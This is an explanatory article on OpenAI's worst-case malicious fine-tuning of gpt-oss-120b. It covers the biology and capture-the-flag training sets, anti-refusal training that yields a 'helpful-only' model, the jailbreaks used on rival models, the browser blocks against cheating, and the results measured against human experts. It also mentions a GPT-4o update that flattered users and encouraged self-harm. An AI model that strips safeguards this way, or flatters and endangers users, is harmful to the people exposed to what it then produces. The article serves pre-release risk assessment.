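# How AI developers build training data to simulate malicious fine-tuning before releasing model weights

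## What is a worst-case fine-tuning test, and why does it need its own dataset?

A worst-case fine-tuning test is an experiment an AI developer runs before releasing a model. The developer retrains a copy to be harmful, roughly as an attacker might after release, and measures how dangerous the result is. The test matters for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model and train it further, which is called fine-tuning.

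An attacker who wanted a model to be good at breaking into computer networks would fine-tune it on material about how to do that. A developer who wants to know how far that attacker would get has to find a substitute for the material, called a proxy dataset. If the substitute is much worse than the attacker's data, the developer will underestimate how dangerous the attacker's model would be.

The best documented case is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They call this procedure malicious fine-tuning (MFT), and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

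### Why testing the released model is not enough

Wallace and colleagues note that in other recent open-weight releases, developers estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates describe the model only as released, and can reveal little about what it could do after fine-tuning. For example, OpenAI tested gpt-oss on long-form questions about creating biological threats, written with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The released model scored about zero because it always refused, so the score reflected its willingness to answer and almost nothing about its knowledge. After malicious fine-tuning, the same model scored above the human expert baseline, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20%.

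The developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers, so besides training the model to refuse harmful requests, it can filter inputs and outputs, ban accounts and patch faults. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone who has a model's weights can easily switch off a filter released with them. They also contrast two OpenAI models. OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face.

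Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, similarly calls for evaluators to approximate the high end of what an attacker could get out of a model, including by fine-tuning it if the company plans to release the weights.

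The term "worst-case" slightly overstates what the test shows, which is the best result one team reached with the methods and data it had. Bringing out the most a model can do, whether by training, tools or repeated attempts, is generally called elicitation. In the same framework, OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because the techniques keep improving.

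### Two ways to train, and what each one consumes

The data a developer needs depends on the kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, trainers adjust the weights to make the model more likely to produce text like a set of example answers, so they need good answers before they start. These are cheap to get for routine tasks, but for tasks at the limit of what specialists can do, trainers must pay specialists to write them or find another model that can already do the work.

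In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. RL doesn't require written example answers, but the tasks must be of suitable difficulty, because a model that never succeeds gives the grader nothing to reward. The grader must also reliably distinguish success from failure.

Some computer security tasks are easy to grade automatically. In a capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, the player exploits a deliberately vulnerable program to recover a hidden string, so the grader only has to check the string. Biology has no equivalent, because a laboratory plan has to be tested in the laboratory to find out whether it works. A grader that sees only text therefore needs an answer key or a scoring guide that an expert has vetted.

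Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on RL, but they also tried training gpt-oss to imitate successful attempts at some of their CTF challenges. These attempts came from an internal forerunner of o3, one of OpenAI's closed reasoning models. The imitation training brought no improvement. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI calls RL the most apt approach and says that its training system adds new capabilities while preserving the way the model reasons. The proxy datasets for gpt-oss are therefore mostly collections of gradable tasks, and an attacker who had only expert documents would still need to turn them into such tasks before using them for RL.

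### Removing refusals and raising capability

Malicious fine-tuning has two aims, and they place very different demands on data.

One aim is to stop the model from refusing. Wallace and colleagues call this anti-refusal training, and the result is usually called a "helpful-only" model. They rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate on such requests close to 0% while maintaining its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This training depends little on specialist data, because the model only has to learn to answer using what it already knows. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have already fine-tuned to disable safeguards. A developer's data for this purpose is therefore unlikely to be much worse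 than an attacker's.

The other aim is to make the model better at biology or hacking. The tasks have to exercise skills the model lacks, and someone has to know what those skills are. According to Wallace and colleagues, collecting such data takes careful curation by domain experts. They describe their own collection as relatively small, with gaps in the skills it covers, and say that assembling parts of the biology data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. Because these skills are dual-use, a laboratory that fine-tunes a model for ordinary science could also raise its dangerous capabilities, even with no malicious intent.

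These two aims need to be considered separately when interpreting the gpt-oss results, where the specialist data seems to have added rather little. Biology scores rose substantially, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to anti-refusal training and to the web browser that the model learned to use. In cybersecurity, the original model never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and domain training produced only a slight gain on the hardest CTFs, within the margin of error.

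This could mean that gpt-oss had already learned most of what such data could teach it, or that the data was too limited to teach it much. For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues offer some evidence for the first explanation, since most of the failures they saw were general ones, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which more hacking puzzles would not obviously fix. For biology, the question is more open. Settling it would require repeating the training with better data, which the developer did not have.

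Casper and colleagues raise the same uncertainty for the whole field. They observe that even when a model's safeguards withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning, running the attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Computing power is then no real obstacle, but they consider it unclear how much of an obstacle obtaining training data is. If good data is easy to obtain, the developer's substitute is probably about as good as anyone's. Otherwise, the outcome of a test depends heavily on whose data went into it.

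### The attacker OpenAI assumed

A worst-case fine-tuning test needs a threat model, a description of who the attacker is and what they can do. Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker with technical expertise, knowledge of machine learning and access to strong RL infrastructure. This attacker can collect data in the harmful domain and spend heavily on computing, for example a seven-figure sum in US dollars. The attacker cannot train a model of gpt-oss's level from scratch, but can do substantial further training on an existing one.

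OpenAI made a generous assumption about attackers' infrastructure. It used the same RL system that it uses to train its own reasoning models, and few attackers would have anything as good.

The line between fine-tuning a model and building one is less clear than it sounds. OpenAI reports that the training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed price of two dollars an hour, that comes to about $4.2 million, a seven-figure sum like this adversary's budget. Failed experiments, staff and data add to the cost of a model, but the budget alone does not keep the adversary from training one from scratch. The assumption that it would fine-tune an existing model instead depends largely on its assumed lack of expertise.

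The threat model is vaguest about data. It gives an order of magnitude for the attacker's budget and uses OpenAI's own infrastructure as a stand-in for the attacker's. Its only description of the data is that the adversary "is able to collect in-domain data for harmful capabilities", without a quantity, quality or source. In practice, the simulated attacker has whatever data OpenAI managed to assemble. METR (2025), a research organisation that reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement, had asked OpenAI to clarify its assumptions about computing, expertise and data access, and considers the published threat model an adequate answer. METR also notes that it was not asked about actors with more resources than OpenAI's definition allows, such as a biology start-up that did major retraining and then released its own weights.

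It makes sense to assume such a capable attacker even though OpenAI's main worry in biology, as the next definition shows, is what a novice could do, because the person who fine-tunes the model need not be the person who misuses it. A skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered model, as Tse and colleagues point out, and ordinary users can then download it.

### High capability and marginal risk

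Once the fine-tuned model exists, the developer needs something to hold it against. OpenAI used two yardsticks.

One is absolute and comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which defines High capability as a level at which a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, which it could do by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.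 A higher level, Critical, covers qualitatively new threats.

None of this translates directly into a test score. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, weighs the test results alongside other evidence and recommends a verdict. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Outsiders can only compare the model's results with those of other models. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and on the company's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and trailed it on the others. The committee concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain, even after fine-tuning. The criteria may change, as OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness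 Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

The other measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what already available models and tools allow. A model well below High could still add considerable risk if it were far ahead of every other open model, while a model above High might add very little if an equally capable one were already free to download. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and found that on most of the biology tests at least one of them already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before malicious fine-tuning. They did not give these three models the same malicious training, so the comparison understates what an attacker could already do with them and probably overstates what gpt-oss adds.

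Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a well-known weakness of marginal risk. If every developer compares its model with the last one released, open models can reach High or beyond through a series of small steps, without any single release appearing responsible. They therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

### Data for training, data for testing

Both yardsticks rely on tests, and the tests are substitutes too. A proxy evaluation tests a model on harmless or less harmful tasks that experts think need the same skills as the harmful ones. For example, finding the mistake in an ordinary laboratory protocol is harmless, but somebody trying to make a pathogen would need to be able to do it. Most of the tests in the gpt-oss study are proxy evaluations.

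People easily confuse a proxy evaluation with a proxy dataset, partly because the same material can serve as either. OpenAI, for example, trained gpt-oss on the easier CTF challenges and kept the professional ones for the final test. The two fail in different ways. A weak proxy dataset leaves the developer with a less capable model than an attacker would produce, so even a perfect test of that model will be falsely reassuring. With a weak proxy evaluation, the developer may misjudge a model that is as capable as an attacker's. Developers also have to keep the two separate. If test questions or their answers appear in the training data, or on web pages the model can look up, the score rises for reasons unrelated to skill, a problem known as contamination.

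Even a separate dataset may not be independent of the test, however. ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols, was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 had not exceeded the expert baseline. METR therefore urged OpenAI to fine-tune on data more like it, and OpenAI added a synthetic set of protocols with deliberate errors. The advice was sensible, because a model that still falls short of the experts after practising for the test gives better evidence of a real limit than one that never practised. But OpenAI then chose some of its training data to suit the test, and an attacker would make the same choice only to the extent that the test resembles the attacker's task.

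## What did OpenAI train gpt-oss on to test its biological risk?

For the biology half of their study, Wallace and colleagues combined public question sets, OpenAI's own biology and chemistry sets, laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes, web-browsing tasks, and anti-refusal data. The browsing tasks made the model better at finding information and the anti-refusal data made it more willing to give it, so any specialist knowledge had to come from the other three sources.

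OpenAI started from a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b. It had already filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the model's pretraining data and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. The model had also been through a lot of RL on general problems, so Wallace and colleagues expected further training to sharpen particular skills without changing the model dramatically.

### The five groups of data

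| Group | Contents | Skill it was meant to raise |
|---|---|---|
| Public question sets | Biology questions from GPQA; biology and chemistry questions from WMDP; Cloning Scenarios from LAB-Bench; BioLP-bench | Graduate-level reasoning, hazardous knowledge, planning of molecular biology work, understanding of laboratory protocols |
| Internal sets | A brainstorming set on tacit knowledge; multiple-choice questions on organic chemistry; a "bio translation" set | Practical know-how, chemical naming and reactions |
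| Synthetic protocol errors | Protocols from the internet into which o3 had introduced mistakes | Finding out why a laboratory procedure fails |
| Browsing data | Tasks from the training of Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for long web searches | Finding and combining information online |
| Anti-refusal data | Unsafe requests, with a reward for complying | Willingness to answer |

Wallace and colleagues state a purpose for the protocol errors, the browsing data and the anti-refusal data. The purposes listed in the table for the public and internal sets are inferred from their contents.

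The public sets are all benchmarks, which measure what models can do. GPQA contains science questions that are hard to answer with a search engine. LAB-Bench tests skills that biologists use in research, and its Cloning Scenarios cover molecular cloning, the routine work of joining and copying pieces of DNA. BioLP-bench tests how well a model understands protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. WMDP is meant to measure hazardous knowledge and help developers remove it from their models, but OpenAI used its questions to try to increase that knowledge. Anyone can download these sets, so an attacker could train on the same data.

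The internal sets would be harder for an outsider to match. OpenAI created the brainstorming set with Gryphon Scientific, which also worked on its tests. The set covers tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people gain by doing the work and seldom write down. Wallace and colleagues name the "bio translation" set but don't explain what the model had to translate.

OpenAI also doesn't disclose the size of any group, although it gives an exact count of tasks for the cybersecurity run. Nor does it disclose the mixing weights, which determine how often training draws a task from each group. Without these figures, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI mostly trained the model to research on the web or to do biology tasks such as correcting protocols.

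In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI says it trained the model with "in-domain human expert data relevant to biorisk". This is a little generous. The description fits the set from Gryphon Scientific and perhaps the public benchmarks, but a language model, o3, produced the errors in the protocols. Those protocols were the only biology data that Wallace and colleagues say they built to close a specific gap between the model and human experts.

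### Training the model to search

gpt-oss could use a web browser before the biology run began. Wallace and colleagues wanted to make it better at this because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raises scores on biology tests. During the run, the model worked on a task by writing out its reasoning, and it could break off to search or open a page. The text it found became part of what it had to work with, and it went on reasoning from there. Because the training was end-to-end, a reward for a good result strengthened all the steps that led to it, including the decision to search and the choice of what to search for.

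A model that has a browser and searches well can look up facts it never learned, so there is less to gain from teaching it facts that are easy to find. Specialist data should matter more for what the web covers badly, such as tacit knowledge or the judgement needed to work out which step ruined an experiment.

A browser also makes testing harder, because the model may find the answers online. OpenAI blocked a list of websites during the tests most exposed to this. For the ProtocolQA test, the blocked sites included protocols.io, where scientists share their procedures. OpenAI then used a classifier to flag attempts that looked like cheating, and staff reviewed every flagged attempt.

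The block was necessary, but it also prevented the model from looking up the original protocol, as a real user could. Each ProtocolQA question contains a published protocol with a mistake in it, and the quickest way to find the mistake is to compare the faulty copy with the original. With the block in place, the score is a reasonable measure of the model's own ability to diagnose a problem, but it probably understates how much help a person with the model and an internet connection would get when the protocol is published.

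### Why the public sets could not serve as tests

Once OpenAI had trained on a public benchmark, it could no longer use that benchmark to test the resulting model. A model that trains repeatedly on the same question can learn which answer is rewarded without learning why it is right. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, trains on all 100, and then answers 95 correctly. Its score would be the same whether it had learned some biology that would help with new questions or had memorised 35 answers.

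None of the public training sets is among the biology tests that Wallace and colleagues report for the fine-tuned model. Their GPQA check of the model after anti-refusal training is sound, but it would mean much less for a model that had also trained on GPQA's biology questions.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss partly on the Cloning Scenarios from LAB-Bench, which is also the source of the ProtocolQA test. The questions are different, so memorising answers wouldn't help, but tasks from one research team may be similar in style, and a model can get better at that style. OpenAI reduced the similarity by turning ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones, though its stated reason was to make the test harder and more realistic.

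The same issue arises with Gryphon Scientific, which helped make a training set on tacit knowledge and two of the tests, one of them also on tacit knowledge. OpenAI describes that test as uncontaminated because its staff and Gryphon wrote it in-house and never published it. That rules out copies on the web, but the test could still resemble the training set, since both came from the same collaboration. Such overlap is less of a concern than usual in a worst-case test, because it would make gpt-oss look more dangerous than it is.

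Developers who train on existing benchmarks have to replace them with new tests, which experts must write. OpenAI made one for this study, called TroubleshootingBench. The company asked scientists with PhDs to write out protocols that they had personally used in the laboratory and that were not available online. Protocols adapted from a publication had to differ significantly in at least several steps. The scientists submitted more than a hundred, and after a round of checking OpenAI kept 52, with three questions on each.

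### Results against human experts

OpenAI relied on four main biology tests of its own and ran four more with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of new biotechnologies. All the scores date from August 2025. The table shows how the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored on OpenAI's four tests.

| Test | Task | Human baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
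| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on unwritten know-how | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (expert consensus) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Short answers correcting errors in published protocols | 42% (median expert), 54% (described in two ways) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answers correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |

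gpt-oss was good at answering text questions about biology but much worse at working out why a procedure had failed. OpenAI used "baseline" to mean several different things, so the details of each baseline matter.

For ProtocolQA, nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience answered the same 108 questions as the models. Each question described a protocol containing a serious mistake and the result of following it, and the scientists had to say how to fix it. Wallace and colleagues give 54% as the 80th-percentile score, which only about one expert in five exceeds. In the model card, OpenAI calls the same 54% the "consensus expert baseline" and adds a median of 42%. An 80th-percentile score is the result of one fairly good expert working alone, while a consensus score pools the experts' answers, usually by taking the majority answer. Neither document explains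 the discrepancy.

The outcome is the same however the 54% is labeled, because every model OpenAI tested also scored below the median expert's 42%. But the label affects the size of the gap. If 54% is what one good scientist can do alone, a group working together would probably do better, so the models would be further behind a group than they are behind 54%.

The two measures of expert performance differ widely on the Tacit Knowledge test. Its questions are meant to be obscure to outsiders, and answering them should require knowing people in the field, tracking down a paper's author, or having tried the procedure. The 80th-percentile expert scored 63%, while the experts' most common answers scored 80%. All the models scored between the two, above most individual experts but below the experts as a group. METR counted three biology tests on which o3 had exceeded the expert baseline. Tacit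 Knowledge is probably one of them, but o3 exceeded only the 63% baseline on that test.

Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer each question several times independently and took the most common answer, but its score on this test did not rise. This is probably because repeated attempts by one model tend to share the same gaps in knowledge, whereas experts have different gaps and can correct each other. The result suggests that the model lacked knowledge or judgement, rather than making mostly careless errors.

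On Gryphon Free Response, the fine-tuned model beat the experts' baseline of only about 20%. The questions cover five stages, from the first idea for a biological threat to its release. An AI grader compared each answer with a detailed scoring guide, and OpenAI checked the grader's marks against those of a biosecurity expert. The experts probably scored this low because the guide rewards complete answers, which few people write. Language models are good at long, complete answers, particularly with a browser, so beating the experts here is weaker evidence of practical ability than beating them at correcting protocols would be.

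TroubleshootingBench comes closest to measuring practical ability. Its questions involve errors a person might make at the bench, such as when breaking up a tissue sample, and the model can't look up the protocol. However, the human baseline is rather fragile because it comes from twelve experts, tested on one question from each protocol. With twelve people, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, and a different group could have moved it by several points. The models also fell short on ProtocolQA, which used a separate group of nineteen experts, and this makes the overall finding more secure.

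### SecureBio's four tests

The tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio were broader. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test measures knowledge needed to work with selected pathogens, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test uses 200 questions to measure knowledge of basic laboratory methods. Virology Troubleshooting consists of practical problems in virology. World-class Biology has 70 open questions on topics that only a few experts know about.

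Wallace and colleagues report that, on average across the four, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

Wallace and colleagues give a human baseline only for Virology Troubleshooting, where the average expert scores 22%, but that score isn't directly comparable with the models' scores. The experts took the original test, which includes laboratory photographs. Because gpt-oss can't process images, all the models took a text-only selection of 101 questions. OpenAI notes in the model card that a text-only model is less useful for laboratory work that depends on seeing things, a limit that the text-only questions can't reveal.

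SecureBio also ran tests that are harder to score, including open-ended design problems, agent tasks and manual attempts to get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI's summary differs from the average above. It says the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than an ordinary DeepSeek R1-0528 but remained below OpenAI's o3 models "in overall reliability and depth". Both summaries could be right, because a model can match another on short questions and still be less reliable on long tasks, which are where somebody trying to make a pathogen would need help.

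The comparison is already dated, because SecureBio has since run the same four tests on a newer pre-release model. That model scored higher on the virology questions than any other model SecureBio had tested.

### Comparison with o3 and with other open models

Wallace and colleagues used o3 as their main point of reference, in a helpful-only version so that refusals would not lower its score. OpenAI had a more capable model in biology at the time, ChatGPT Agent, which it released in July 2025 and treated as High capability.

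Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned gpt-oss led on only one test, Tacit Knowledge, and by a single point. In the model card, OpenAI reports that o3 scored highest on that test too. The results may differ because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final copy of gpt-oss, while OpenAI used the release version in the model card. In any case, a one-point lead is too small to matter, so gpt-oss and o3 were about equal on Tacit Knowledge, and o3 was better at correcting a protocol.

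The comparison with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking was less even because these models had not been maliciously fine-tuned and had no browser on OpenAI's four tests. OpenAI used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, to get them to answer the Gryphon questions.

Despite its advantages, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was not far ahead of its three open-weight rivals. Wallace and colleagues found that it was comparable to Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge, slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA, and within the margin of error of all three on Gryphon Free Response. It had a statistically significant lead only on TroubleshootingBench. The original gpt-oss also had a significant lead there, so the malicious training can't be the main explanation.

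Because of this imbalance, a tie is more informative than a lead for gpt-oss. A rival that matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss without extra training is probably at least as capable.

Wallace and colleagues tried to correct part of the imbalance by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search tool that appeared to run on DeepSeek R1, to estimate what an open model could do with browsing. No comparable estimate exists for Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking. Both models came out during the study, too late for SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI relied on its own follow-up comparisons to conclude that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

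That conclusion mattered a good deal to the argument for release. When DeepSeek R1-0528 was the only rival, gpt-oss had a small but fairly consistent lead in biology. Once Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking were available, OpenAI could say that no single open model consistently outperformed the others. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, Wallace and colleagues conclude that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited, and keep the caveat that it may marginally increase biological capabilities.

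### Where the improvement came from

Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement in biology partly to the end of refusals and partly to "increased bio capabilities". They are more specific in a passing remark about why the cybersecurity training achieved so little, where they credit most of the biology improvement to anti-refusal training and the browser. If that remark is right, the public question sets, the internal sets and the protocol errors together contributed the smaller part.

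This means that an attacker with no biology data could have obtained most of the measured increase by training away the model's refusals and giving it a good browser. It also suggests that the result did not depend much on the quality of OpenAI's specialist data, so the weaknesses of that data would matter less. How far to trust this depends on how well OpenAI could separate the causes of the increase.

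The effect of anti-refusal training is the easiest to isolate because Wallace and colleagues report scores for a version of gpt-oss that had only that training. They saw substantial refusals on only one of OpenAI's four tests, Gryphon Free Response, so most of the benefit of anti-refusal training must appear there. The model was already answering questions on Tacit Knowledge, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, so any improvement on those tests had to come from something other than anti-refusal training.

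Refusals can also be a problem on tests that look less alarming. In its later work, SecureBio found that two closed models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused 35% to 90% of the questions on its pathogen and molecular biology tests. The models scored well on the questions they answered.

Separating the browser's effect from that of the specialist data is much harder, because the model trained on both in the same run. Researchers usually do this with an ablation, repeating the training without one dataset or tool to see how much the score falls. Wallace and colleagues report no run that included the browsing and anti-refusal data but left out the biology data. They may well be right that most of the improvement came from sources other than the biology data, as they could watch the scores during training and read the model's attempts. But their judgement is about the whole run and doesn't show how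 much any of the specialist datasets contributed.

The synthetic set of protocol errors is the most informative case, because gpt-oss was furthest from the experts on protocol errors and this dataset was therefore the most likely to change the verdict. OpenAI kept ProtocolQA as a required part of its assessment, even though a reviewer had recommended dropping it because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. Wallace and colleagues report that the model still fell short of the experts "even with the additional targeted data".

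One explanation is that the skill is hard to learn from text, because experts draw on having seen experiments fail. The other, which there is reason to take seriously, is that the training data was not good enough. o3 put the errors into the protocols, but it scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA, so it may have planted mistakes that were easier to spot than the ones people make. The training task also seems to have differed from the test. In training, the model had to identify a mistake in an altered protocol, whereas in ProtocolQA it is told how the experiment turned out and has to work out a remedy. An attacker with records of real failed experiments would have material much closer to the test, and closer to the practical problem.

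According to METR, an earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated how well models performed, and OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. The published result is more trustworthy than the first. The error also shows that a fault in a single test can affect the apparent gap between a model and the experts, and the case for more training data rested on that gap.

The published results don't show whether the chemistry training data worked. That data included chemistry questions from WMDP and three kinds of organic chemistry question, but all eight tests are about biology, even though OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats biological and chemical risks as one category. If the chemistry data made gpt-oss much better at dangerous chemistry, these tests would be unlikely to detect it.

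Which data caused the improvement also matters for later models. OpenAI later fine-tuned gpt-oss to make gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models for classifying content, and released them without repeating the worst-case test. In its technical report on those models, OpenAI reasons that the earlier estimate still applies because they were "trained without any additional biological or cybersecurity data". But if most of the improvement in the biology run came from data with no biology in it, the absence of biology data is weaker evidence for that conclusion. A better reason to rely on the earlier estimate is that OpenAI had already given the parent model both anti-refusal training and intensive practice with a browser, so a modest amount of unrelated fine-tuning would probably not make the new models much more capable.

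## What did OpenAI train gpt-oss on to test its cyber risk?

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 public capture-the-flag challenges for the cybersecurity half of their study. The training barely changed the model's scores, and it is unclear whether the model or the data limited the improvement.

### The challenges and how OpenAI divided them

The challenges came from competitions such as CSAW, SEKAI and GoogleCTF. They covered cryptography, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), binary exploitation (feeding a running program input that makes it misbehave), forensics and web applications, among other areas. An expert at OpenAI sorted most of them into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. Except for some at the high-school level, each sorted challenge had to require at least two linked steps and more than copying a textbook example.

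| Material | Level | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 264 CTF challenges | High school, collegiate and uncategorised | Training |
| Cybench | Professional | Deciding when to stop training |
| OpenAI's professional CTF challenges | Professional | Final test |
| Five cyber ranges (simulated networks) | Four easy, one medium | Final test |

A model that trains too long on the same 264 challenges can keep improving on them while getting worse at new ones. Trainers therefore test it periodically on separate tasks to decide when to stop, and keep the version that does best. Wallace and colleagues used Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 challenges, after dropping a few that overlapped with their other sets. If they had used the final test to choose a version, they would have picked whichever one happened to do well on it, and the reported score would have been too high.

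The separation is not perfect. According to *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of AI security agents that takes cost into account, SEKAI is one of the four competitions behind Cybench and also supplied challenges for OpenAI's own sets. As with the overlaps in the biology data, any effect of this overlap would only make gpt-oss look more capable than it is.

### A task that grades itself

During training, gpt-oss worked in a terminal with common security tools installed. It reasoned about the challenge, ran a command and used the output to choose its next step. If it found the hidden string, called the flag, it submitted the flag for grading. In the version of Cybench that *Beyond Success Rate* describes, the grader only checks whether the submitted text contains the flag, regardless of capitalization.

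Checking a flag means comparing two strings, which takes almost no compute, so it suits RL, which needs a great many graded attempts. The model can't earn the reward with a plausible but wrong answer, as it might when an AI grades an essay on biology, and a flag is normally too long to guess. Mistakes still happen, and Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, found four bugs in a public teaching collection where people had recorded many of the flags by hand. Other challenges generate a new flag each time they start, so a model can't memorise it.

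The drawback of this all-or-nothing reward is that a model that finds the weakness but fails at the last step gets the same reward as one that makes no progress. This is a reason to train on the easier levels.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

OpenAI also gave the model a web browser. People who solve competition challenges often publish write-ups of their solutions, and organisers publish the source code, so a model with open internet access could search for the name of a challenge and copy the solution.

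Access to write-ups would have spoiled the training as well as the test. RL would have rewarded the model for finding write-ups, which an attacker on a company's network doesn't have, and the model would have learned little about security.

Wallace and colleagues had o3 search for every site with a write-up or source code for each challenge, repeated the search a few times to catch any it had missed, and blocked all the domains it found. They also blocked any page that contained a challenge's flag or name, except for a few names that were ordinary security terms. They saw no cheating through the browser.

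When Zhuo and colleagues gave models write-ups as hints, with the flags removed, success rates rose by up to 64% in relative terms. Without the blocks, it would have been hard to tell how much of any gain came from skill rather than from write-ups.

Even with pages blocked, gpt-oss may have been trained on write-ups of older challenges, because its pretraining data runs to June 2024. If so, the scores overstate the model's skill both before and after fine-tuning.

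The blocks may also have been too broad. SEKAI's organisers publish their source code on GitHub, but the site also hosts much of the code and documentation that a security researcher would consult. If OpenAI blocked all of GitHub, as its description implies, the browser became much less useful for legitimate research.

### Results on CTFs and cyber ranges

OpenAI ran each CTF challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. This measure is generous because a model that solves a challenge only once in 16 attempts scores 75% on it, the chance that a random 12 of those attempts include the success.

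On the professional challenges, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss and 3 percentage points below o3. The gain over the original was within the confidence interval, the range of scores that chance could plausibly explain. Wallace and colleagues report 95% intervals, but they describe taking the 5th and 95th percentiles, which gives a 90% interval. They also resampled only the attempts at each challenge, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of challenges. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than reported, and the data are consistent with either a somewhat bigger gain or none.

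The cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish in a simulated network. In the hardest of OpenAI's five ranges, the model had to move between several of an online shop's machines and exploit several weaknesses. OpenAI made 30 attempts at each range, and every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some attempts succeeded when OpenAI gave the models a rough plan of attack, but the model card says that none did.

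Wallace and colleagues had no human baseline for these tests, though they expect a security professional could solve all the ranges and most of the CTFs. They treat poor scores as strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need to attack on its own. That seems a fair reading of the 0%, but a test on which every model scores zero can't show whether fine-tuning helped. gpt-oss could have become much better at the early stages of an attack and still scored zero.

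The researchers also tried other ways to raise the CTF score. They trained gpt-oss to imitate the o3 forerunner's solutions to the high-school and uncategorised challenges. In one variant, gpt-oss first reworded the solutions so that they would be closer to what it would naturally write. In a separate experiment without further training, gpt-oss proposed several possible next commands at each step and chose the best. None of these methods added more than four points.

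### The estimate of 367 attempts

An attacker can also keep trying. METR had asked OpenAI to show how scores in biology and cybersecurity rise with more test-time compute. For the CTFs, Wallace and colleagues plotted pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 20%, for example, seven attempts give a 79% chance of at least one success.

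A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts aren't really independent. Wallace and colleagues allow for this with an extra exponent, α:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

The attempts are independent when α is 1, and each extra attempt adds less when α is lower. At α = 0.5, for instance, 49 attempts are equivalent to seven independent ones. The researchers fitted this curve to their scores and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges.

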